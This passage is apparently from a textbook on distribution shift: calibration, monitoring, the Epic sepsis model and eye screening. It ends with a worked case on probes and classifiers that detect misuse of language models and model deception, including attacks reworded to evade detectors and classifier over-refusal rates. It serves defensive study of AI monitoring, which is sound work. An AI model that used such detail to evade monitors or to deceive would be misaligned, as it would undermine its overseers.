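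Pretrained models have since become much stronger, so the question is now what unlabelled data can still add. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, tested this on road scenes, applying unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) to a vision foundation model (VFM). They fine-tuned a large DINOv2 model to assign each pixel to a class, with and without unlabelled pictures of real street scenes from Cityscapes. Their method is an elaborate form of self-training in which a copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of past weights, labels the unlabelled pictures. Uncertain predictions count less, and a penalty keeps the features close to the pretrained ones. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.

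| Labelled training data | Labelled data only | With unlabelled Cityscapes pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic set, from a computer game | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| Three synthetic sets, including SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| Three synthetic sets, including UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| One real set | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| Three real sets | 83.0 | 82.7 |

Unlabelled pictures helped less when the labelled data was better, and added nothing when the labelled data came from three real sets. Plain self-training, which assigns labels once and never updates them, gained only 1.8 points with labelled data from the computer game and 1.0 with the set that includes UrbanSyn. Using more unlabelled pictures from Cityscapes did not help either.

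Unlabelled data were most useful for limiting the harm from a poor choice of synthetic data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the score by 3.8 points without unlabelled images, but by only 0.7 with them. This protection is valuable because a developer who has no labels from the new site cannot tell which synthetic dataset is better.

After training on the three synthetic sets with UrbanSyn, fine-tuning on 186 labelled Cityscapes pictures raised the score from 79.7 to 83.0, while unlabelled pictures alone raised it to 81.5. Using both the labelled and unlabelled pictures raised it to 85.1, the same score as fine-tuning on the full labelled set, which is 16 times as large. These results may not carry over fully to the brackets, because each street scene has a label for every pixel and so provides much more information than a single label of "cracked" or "sound". Englert and colleagues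 also started from synthetic data that already worked well. They doubt that gains of a few points justify the extra complexity for self-driving cars.

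## Setting the threshold, estimating accuracy and monitoring in service

The bracket classifier gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how common cracks are. Take again the classifier from the section on test data, which catches a share *S* = 90% of cracked brackets and raises a false alarm on a share *F* = 5% of sound ones (a specificity of 95%). If a share π of all brackets are cracked, the share of alarms that are correct is

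$$\frac{S\pi}{S\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 brackets, this works out as follows:

| Brackets that are cracked | Cracks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The classifier has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in all three rows. When 1% of brackets are cracked, there are 99 sound brackets for every cracked one, so a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To make half the alarms correct, the developer would have to cut that rate to 0.9% without losing any sensitivity.

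### Correcting scores for class frequency

The same problem affects the scores themselves. Suppose half the training pictures showed cracks and the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of the training-type pictures with a score of 0.80 are cracked. Write *s* for the score, π_P for the share of cracked brackets in training and π_Q for their share in use. Written as odds, the label-shift formula from the first section then gives the corrected score *s*′:

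$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi_Q/(1-\pi_Q)}{\pi_P/(1-\pi_P)}$$

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 that a bracket is cracked. In balanced training data the odds of a crack are 1, while a frequency of 1% in use gives odds of 1/99. Multiplying the score's odds by the odds in use and dividing by the training odds gives 4/99, a probability of about 0.04. At the second factory, where 10% of brackets are cracked, the same score gives a probability of about 0.31.

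The correction assumes pure label shift, so the corrected score can still be wrong if weaker lamps have changed the pictures. It also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

A corrected score of 0.04 may still justify an alarm. If a missed crack costs *c*_M and a needless inspection costs *c*_F, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of a crack exceeds

$$t=\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}$$

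If a missed crack costs 49 times as much as an inspection, the threshold *t* is 2%, and an inspector should look at the bracket even though it is 96% likely to be sound. The equivalent threshold on the uncorrected score is 0.67. A company that read the original score of 0.80 as an 80% chance of a crack might scrap the bracket without inspecting it.

A developer who does not know how common cracks are at the new factory can estimate it from the share *r* of brackets that the classifier flags:

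$$\pi_Q=\frac{r-F}{S-F}$$

If the classifier flags 13.5% of the brackets, the estimated frequency of cracked brackets is 10%. This again assumes pure label shift. If the weaker lamps had raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 13.5%, the classifier would flag the same share even with no cracked brackets. Labelling 400 randomly chosen brackets avoids the assumption and gives the frequency to within about 3 percentage points.

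### Rebalanced training data

When one class is rare, developers often balance the training set by discarding examples of the common class (undersampling), repeating examples of the rare one (oversampling) or interpolating new rare examples with SMOTE. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared these methods with leaving the data unchanged. They used logistic regression to predict whether a tumour in or near the ovaries was malignant, with data on 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour.

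Average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method, so rebalancing did not improve the ranking of patients. But it made the predicted risks far too high. The calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, was close to zero without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

That error is almost exactly what the correction formula predicts. Moving from 19.2% malignant tumours in the training data to 50% raises the log-odds by 1.44. The group's simulations, with 2,000 runs for each of 24 combinations of settings, fit the formula too:

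| Frequency of the rare class | Intercept predicted by the formula | Median intercept after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

People rebalance because a classifier trained on the original data seems to ignore the rare class. With a threshold of 0.5, the group's models caught only about 30% of malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 kept the probabilities accurate and gave about the same result as rebalancing, with sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%.

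In the simulations, undersampling often lowered the AUROC, as expected from a method that discards data. With 2,500 examples and a rare class of 1%, it leaves about 25 of each class. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed the average error in the probabilities after any of the methods. But SMOTE also made the probabilities too extreme, which changing the intercept does not correct.

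These experiments covered only logistic regression with at most 24 inputs. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026) cites a study in which resampling seemed to improve how some other algorithms ranked cases, though the models often predicted too many events. A developer who trains a neural network on balanced batches should therefore correct the scores afterwards, and compare the result with a network trained on the original data and used with a lower threshold.

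### Estimating accuracy with few labels

The developer cannot tell from unlabelled pictures alone how accurate the classifier is at the second factory. Suppose the classifier flags every picture with a dark line. At the first factory, 10% of brackets are cracked, and a dark line shows on 80% of cracked brackets and 10% of sound ones, so 17% of all pictures show one. At the second factory, 45% of pictures show a dark line.

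If this is covariate shift, a picture with a dark line still has a 47% chance of showing a cracked bracket, and the classifier's error rate is 25%. If it is label shift, half the brackets must now be cracked, and the error rate is 15%. The unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases. If the customer has also changed the definition of a defect, the error rate could be anything.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in use without an assumption that fixes how inputs relate to labels there, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and of the inputs in use. Every accuracy estimate from unlabelled data therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not it is stated.

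Their own method, average thresholded confidence, uses the classifier's confidence in its predictions:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled held-back pictures from the first factory, for example 8%.
2. Find the confidence level that 8% of those pictures fall below, for example 0.71.
3. Count the unlabelled pictures from the second factory that fall below 0.71. If 19% do, the estimated error rate is 19%.

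The method assumes only that the share of pictures below the confidence threshold keeps matching the error rate, so the individual confidence values need not be accurate probabilities. On new photographs of the ImageNet classes, the best version's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, and on a set of satellite images by 2.7. It did much worse when the training and test pictures of a class showed different subtypes of object. On four such datasets, its estimates were off by an average of 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the older methods did worse still.

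Garg and colleagues also prove that the method works in a simple model with a shortcut if the other feature separates the classes perfectly. Without that condition, it can fail badly. In the tray example from the first section, the classifier is less confident when tray and bracket disagree, as they do in 14% of pictures at the first factory. To match the 5% error rate there, the threshold has to be set so that 5 of every 14 of these pictures count as errors. At the second factory, tray and bracket disagree in half the pictures, so the method estimates an error rate of 18%, but the real rate is 50%.

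Another approach is to compare several networks with each other. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied how often pairs of networks give the same answer, which one can measure without labels. The group found that these rates often lie on almost the same line as the networks' accuracies on ordinary and shifted data, the line that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to measure effective robustness. The basic method has four steps:

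1. Train several networks, or save copies of one network at different stages of training.
2. For every pair, measure the agreement on held-back pictures from the first factory and on unlabelled pictures from the second.
3. Transform the agreement rates with Φ⁻¹, as for accuracies, and fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b*.
4. Use that line to convert each network's known accuracy into an estimate for the second factory:

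$$\text{Acc}_Q=\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_P)+b\big)$$

For example, if *a* = 0.9 and *b* = −0.3, a network with 95% accuracy at the first factory should have about 88% accuracy at the second.

The method depends on accuracy and agreement following the same line. In the group's experiments, this held only for neural networks, and only for some shifts. A refined version was usually accurate to within about 2 points when the agreement rates lay close to a line. The rates did not lie close to a line for tissue slides from another hospital or photographs from new wildlife cameras, and the estimates there were off by about 5 points on average. A developer can see a poor fit without labels, which is an advantage over thresholded confidence.

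Even when the fit is good, the networks may share a mistake. If they all classify by the tray, they will agree with each other at the second factory and be wrong half the time. Networks trained on the same pictures are likely to share shortcuts, so this is a serious limitation when labels are scarce.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

With even a small random sample of labels from the second factory, a developer can do better. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a few labelled examples to correct predictions made on many unlabelled ones. Let *Z* be 1 if the classifier is wrong about a bracket and 0 if it is right. Let *g* be a cheap prediction of *Z*, with *n* labelled pictures and *N* unlabelled ones. The estimated error rate is

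$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(\tilde x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Z_i-\lambda\,g(x_i)\big)$$

The original version sets λ to 1. The first term is then the error rate estimated from the predictions, and the second corrects for their average error.

Suppose the developer has a larger network that is too slow for the production line, and predicts an error wherever it disagrees with the classifier:

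1. On 10,000 unlabelled pictures, the two networks disagree 6% of the time.
2. Inspectors label 200 other pictures from the second factory, chosen at random, and find 20 classifier errors.
3. The networks disagree on 13 of these 200 pictures, including 12 of the 20 errors.
4. The disagreements understate the error rate by 7 in 200, or 3.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 9.5%.

The 95% margin of error is

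$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-Z}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{g}}{N}}$$

where the two σ² are the variances of *g* − *Z* and *g*. In this example it is 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the 200 labels alone. The larger network has therefore saved the inspectors about 200 further labels.

The labelled and unlabelled pictures must come from the same distribution, and the developer must not have trained the predictor on the labels used for the correction. If inspectors labelled only pictures that raised an alarm, or pictures from the first factory, the correction could make the estimate worse. Bad predictions do not bias the estimate, but they widen its margin of error. If *g* were a coin toss, the margin would be about 8 points, twice as wide as without predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the remedy of choosing λ according to how useful the predictions are.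 With λ = 0 the formula ignores them, so a good choice of λ never gives a larger variance than the labels alone.

Because this method uses new labels, it can also reveal a change in the customer's rule, which thresholded confidence and agreement cannot. Suppose 8% of brackets have no fault except a scratch that only the new customer rejects. If the classifier passes them all, it makes 8 more errors per 100 brackets than under the old rule, but the pictures, scores and agreements are the same under both rules. So no method can detect every concept shift without new labels.

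### Monitoring after deployment

Conditions can change after the classifier has passed its tests. The easiest way to detect a change is to compare recent inputs with those from a period when the classifier worked well. A program can track the brightness of the pictures, the distribution of scores and the share of alarms. It can also train a second classifier to tell recent pictures from older ones, the same method described in an earlier section for generated messages.

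At a factory where 1% of brackets are cracked, the classifier flags 5.85% of all brackets. If the factory makes 2,000 brackets a day, that means about 117 alarms, and the daily count will nearly always fall between 86 and 148 if nothing changes. If the share of cracked brackets doubles to 2%, the expected count rises only to 134, which is still within those limits. The change is much clearer over 20 working days, when the expected count rises from 2,340 to 2,680, above the upper limit of 2,481. The developer should therefore track both daily and monthly counts, because a lamp failure shows within hours but a slow change may not.

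The inputs can change without making the classifier less accurate. If the factory buys blue trays, a test on the pictures will detect the change immediately, but a classifier that relies on the bracket will work as well as before. With enough pictures, a test will also detect differences too small to matter. Checking many quantities produces false warnings too. Fifty independent daily tests, each with a 1% chance of a false warning, will produce one every two days on average.

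A classifier can become less accurate without triggering a warning. A new labelling rule can change which answers are correct without changing the pictures. A new kind of hairline crack on one bracket in 1,000 has almost no effect on average brightness or the number of alarms, even if the classifier misses every crack.

Someone therefore has to keep labelling a random sample of brackets, including those the classifier passed. Checking only the alarms shows how many are correct but not how many cracks the classifier misses. Suppose inspectors label 100 random brackets a week and the classifier's usual error rate is 5%. In four weeks they should find about 20 errors, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 33. If the error rate doubles, they should find about 40.

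The same 400 brackets would include only about four cracked ones, far too few to track sensitivity. Sampling suspicious pictures more heavily and weighting the results, as described earlier for the test set, makes better use of the inspectors' time. The inspectors should label the brackets without seeing the classifier's answer, which could influence theirs.

A trial run can provide this evidence before anyone depends on the classifier. The classifier scores every bracket at the new factory, but the inspectors work as before and do not see the scores. The developer compares the two sets of decisions and counts the alarms that the threshold would have produced. This tests the real camera, lamps and software together, and a mistake by the classifier cannot let a cracked bracket through. The inspectors may miss cracks too, so a second person should examine the brackets on which the inspectors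 and the classifier disagree, and some on which they agree.

It is best to agree in advance when to stop using the classifier, before there is pressure to keep the production line moving. For the bracket camera, the rules might be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Pictures outside the described operating conditions | Inspect those brackets by hand |
| Number of alarms outside its limits | Label 200 extra random brackets |
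| More than 33 errors in 400 random brackets | Withdraw the classifier and inspect every bracket |
| New camera, supplier or customer rule | Return to a trial run |

A single missed crack at the bolt hole might justify withdrawing the classifier. The factory also needs a named person with the authority to apply the withdrawal rules, and enough trained inspectors to take over. If it has dismissed its inspectors, it cannot withdraw the classifier without stopping production.

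### A sepsis model in US hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's own documentation and related reports put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

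At the hospital's threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so by the formula at the start of this section, about 12% of alarms should be correct and 18% of stays should have an alarm. Both figures match the published results. Fierce Healthcare reports that 12% of alarms were correct, and MedCity News (2021) reports alerts on nearly a fifth of patients. The model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis the doctors had missed.

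Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from the labels. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan group used clinical signs of its onset, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so these orders can be a shortcut, like the chest drain on an X-ray.

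Epic released a new version in 2022 and allowed hospitals to fine-tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it in service on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Specificity | Correct alarms |
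|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But the thresholds did not transfer between hospitals, even after fine-tuning. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alarms was correct because the model's specificity was much lower at Michigan.

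These results count at most one alarm per visit, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the group counted every score above the threshold as an alarm, and treated an alarm as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alarms for each correct one. Silencing repeated alarms for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but most of the remaining alarms were still false.

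The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the model unreliable for them. In Michigan these were 30% of sepsis cases, so the model caught at most 42% of all cases there. The labels may also have made the model look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture of a body fluid, and an alarm can prompt both. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests this effect was small. The group would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms.

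### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried a classifier for diabetic eye disease there. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, and had detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests.

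Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system to grade photographs. They found that local conditions affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. For example, where nurses could not darken the room, some photographs were too poor for the system to grade. An accuracy figure based only on gradable photographs leaves out these patients, who still need an examination. A trial in a few clinics, unlike a test on stored photographs, would have shown how often the system could not grade a photograph.

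A later trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists also read every photograph as a precaution, a safeguard that a busy clinic might not be able to provide. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, some because their photographs were ungradable or their eyesight was poor. A health service using such a system therefore has to plan for these referrals as well as for the classifier's mistakes.

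## A worked case: detecting misuse of a language model

Companies that run large language models want to detect requests for help with serious crimes, such as breaking into a computer network. Such requests are so rare that a random sample of real traffic would contain hardly any. They are also hard to label, because an engineer who tests a company's defences asks much the same questions as a criminal. Developers therefore train their detectors mostly on examples collected by experts or written by language models.

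*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built a detector that flags requests for help with cyberattacks in what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The detector has to handle ordinary questions, a great deal of harmless programming, legitimate security work, conversations of many turns and inputs as long as several books. Ordinary requests are so common that even a low false-alarm rate on them would produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The group therefore weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

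### Activation probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. This is the frozen-features method from the section on pretrained models, with the language model as the body and the probe as the head.

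The simplest probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}a_j$$

Here *a*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j* at one layer, *n* is the number of tokens and *w* is the list of weights that training adjusts. The detector raises an alarm if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold.

A probe needs few examples because it has few weights to fit. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 examples in their training set. Running a probe also takes very little extra computation, because the language model already computes the activations to answer the user. They estimate that a probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have another language model read each request.

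### Short training inputs, long test inputs

The group divided the conditions between the training, validation and test sets as follows:

| Condition | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, legitimate security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legitimate security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long requests | No | No | Yes |
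| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks reworded to escape detection | No | No | Yes |

No request appeared in more than one set. The group made the sets differ even where a condition appears in all three columns. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product, and the ordinary validation and test requests came from another. Of these, the validation requests were unrelated to programming, while the test requests were all about programming.

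The long inputs were partly synthetic. The group made them by surrounding short requests with computer code, and the ordinary long requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Of the 2,147 long attacks made this way, 1,711 contained a request that matched one in the training data, so the group left them out of the test, where a random split would have kept them.

The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. To see why, suppose that every harmful token scores 5, every other token scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A harmful passage of 100 tokens in an input of 500 gives an average of

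$$\frac{100\times5-400\times1}{500}=0.2$$

which raises an alarm. The same passage in an input of 900,000 tokens gives

$$\frac{100\times5-899{,}900\times1}{900{,}000}\approx-0.9993$$

A completely harmless input would score −1. Lowering the threshold enough to separate the two would not work in practice, because the scores of ordinary inputs differ by much more than 0.0007.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average gives 5 in both cases, however long the input is. But a longer input is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high by accident. If one harmless token in a million does so, independently of the others, this affects 0.05% of harmless inputs with 500 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

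An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Suppose it gives a harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The weighted average of the token scores is then about 4.5 in an input of 10,000 tokens, but −0.4 in one of 900,000, because there are enough ordinary tokens to outweigh the harmful ones. A probe can therefore work on every input in a training set of short inputs and still fail on long ones.

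Kramár and colleagues selected a design for further tests that computes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With equal weights, a window with one accidental score of 5 and nine scores of −1 averages −0.4, which is too low to raise an alarm. A window inside the harmful passage still averages 5.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged | Weighted error over all test sets |
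|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Other probes that used a maximum flagged more harmless inputs than the one in the table did. One flagged 44% of ordinary long requests and another flagged 82%.

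Changing the probe's design reduced the share of long attacks missed almost as much as adding long training inputs, at a small fraction of the cost. The attention probe in the table missed 87.9% of long attacks. The windows cut this to 3.0% without any long training inputs. Keeping the original design and adding long training inputs cut it to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for such inputs do not fit into the processors' memory. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the windowed probe would have missed about seven and the retrained probe about three.

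The group concludes that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a good design. That is plausible, but the results do not include a probe trained without the multi-turn conversations, so we cannot tell how much those conversations helped. The training set contained only 41 attacks that develop over a conversation, and the selected probe still missed 26% of such attacks in the test, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

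The random start used in training mattered much less than the probe's design. The group trained each probe from 100 random starts and kept the one with the lowest validation error, which typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points relative to the median start. The gap between the averaging probe and the best design was 3.9 points. The group also used a program, AlphaEvolve, to generate and test about 2,500 designs, and this search also produced probes that take a maximum. The best of these missed 4.8% of long attacks, but this is weaker evidence of generalisation because the search had used some long inputs to choose between designs.

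The long-input problem may not arise in other tasks. On 12 public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well as any other design.

### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues state that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower weighted error than every probe. The order depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. When the researchers cut that weight to a fifth, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

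A company can combine the two detectors by setting two thresholds for the probe's score. It lets through requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and has the language model decide the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, this combination had a lower error than either detector alone, and it could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Referring more requests to Flash than the best setting required made the results worse, because the probe was right more often than Flash on requests where the probe was confident.

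The paper is less clear about how many requests the language model has to read, giving 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The margins of error also overlap for most settings, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google DeepMind has since used these findings to add probes to the public versions of Gemini. People who want to misuse a model look for ways around its detectors, and none of the detectors in this section stops every attempt.

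### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, trained its detectors largely on generated text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution, that sets out forbidden topics, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model then writes requests and answers for each topic, and other programs augment these by translating and paraphrasing them. The researchers also add harmless requests from other sources, which should help with the usual faults of generated text. They fine-tune one language model on these examples to check requests and another to check answers while Claude is still writing them.

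The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so nearly all of these refusals were mistakes. The group had set the thresholds to catch as much misuse as possible and describes the refusal rate as impractical. An improved version used the same rules, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and refused about 1.74%.

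A much longer list of permitted topics, new thresholds and more kinds of augmentation brought the rate down. The group made these changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. A version whose rules covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over Claude without the classifiers, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where harmless requests most resemble forbidden ones.

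Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the system in three steps and measured refusals on real traffic at each:

| System | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 0.036% | 28% |
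| A probe that refers suspicious cases to a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, in a trial of the kind described in the previous section. The probe referred about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system decided these cases using a weighted average of the two scores. Because the system checks a suspicious exchange again instead of refusing it, the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

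Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38% and reports a drop of 87%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, measured for different rules and on a small sample. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design, and the two intermediate systems refused even less. Refusal rates also depend on where developers set the thresholds. The final system improved more in how much compute it used and in the share of harmful requests it caught. That share can't be measured directly from real traffic, so the group estimated it from attempts by hired testers.

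Training a probe to check answers as they appear raises a problem that averaging does not solve. The label applies to a whole conversation, but the harmful part may come late. If two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token:

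$$\sum_{t}u_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad u_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{k}e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here *z̄*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, *y* is the label of the whole conversation and *u*ₜ is the weight. A token with a score of 4 has about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. Low scores on the opening paragraph of a harmful conversation therefore add almost nothing to the loss, while a single high score in a harmless conversation adds a lot. Averaging and weighting each made the probe better at catching harmful requests, and using both worked best.

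The resulting probe caught almost as many harmful requests as a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the scores of the probe and the fine-tuned Haiku helped because their errors overlapped less than those of two fine-tuned language models.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) test generated training data more directly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They looked for conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. The language model GPT-4o invented situations, then wrote messages for each in various tones, lengths and languages. Telltale words gave away the labels in its first attempts, so the group also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier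 could label too easily.

Probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, were tested on six other datasets, mostly of human text, including medical notes and posts about mental health. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be suitable for blocking users directly, though a probe with a higher false-alarm rate could be used to select conversations for a language model to read.

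The test was easier than real use in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes, much as BERT learned to imitate an emotion classifier in the study by Tripto and colleagues. Human annotators largely agreed with GPT-4o, which reduces this concern. But the group also discarded every conversation that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, and these are common in real traffic.

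Some shortcuts remained after the filtering. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the group deleted the word "emergency".

Averaging the token scores worked well here, but taking the maximum generally did not. Kramár and colleagues found the reverse for long inputs. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averaging worked because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Their texts also had at most 4,000 tokens, so averaging diluted the evidence much less than in an input of 900,000 tokens. The right way to combine token scores therefore depends on the operating conditions, particularly how long the inputs are and how much of each input shows its class.

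Further training on just 32 real labelled conversations from the dataset in question greatly improved the probes, and with more of them the probes outperformed the best language model. Training on generated examples first was still better than using real ones alone, even with 256 real ones.

### Detecting deception by the model itself

Detecting when a language model is deceiving its user is a harder task. Experts can read a request about cyberattacks and usually agree on a label. But a false answer may be a deception or an honest mistake, and the text alone often does not show which. Labeling it would require knowing whether the model internally represents the answer as false, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. As a result, hardly any real examples have agreed labels.

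Researchers stage examples of deception, for instance by instructing a model to lie about a fact it otherwise states correctly. Evidence is mixed on whether detectors trained on these examples generalise. McKenzie and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reliably detected deception across quite different datasets, and that other recent studies found truthfulness probes robust to several distribution shifts. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who showed that earlier truthfulness probes failed simple tests of generalisation.

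*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) may help to explain the disagreement. It compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, accounts for 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the training data, the choice of layer or the way of combining token scores. Choosing one probe for every kind of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the probes were chosen using the test results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the kind of deception in advance could get close to it.

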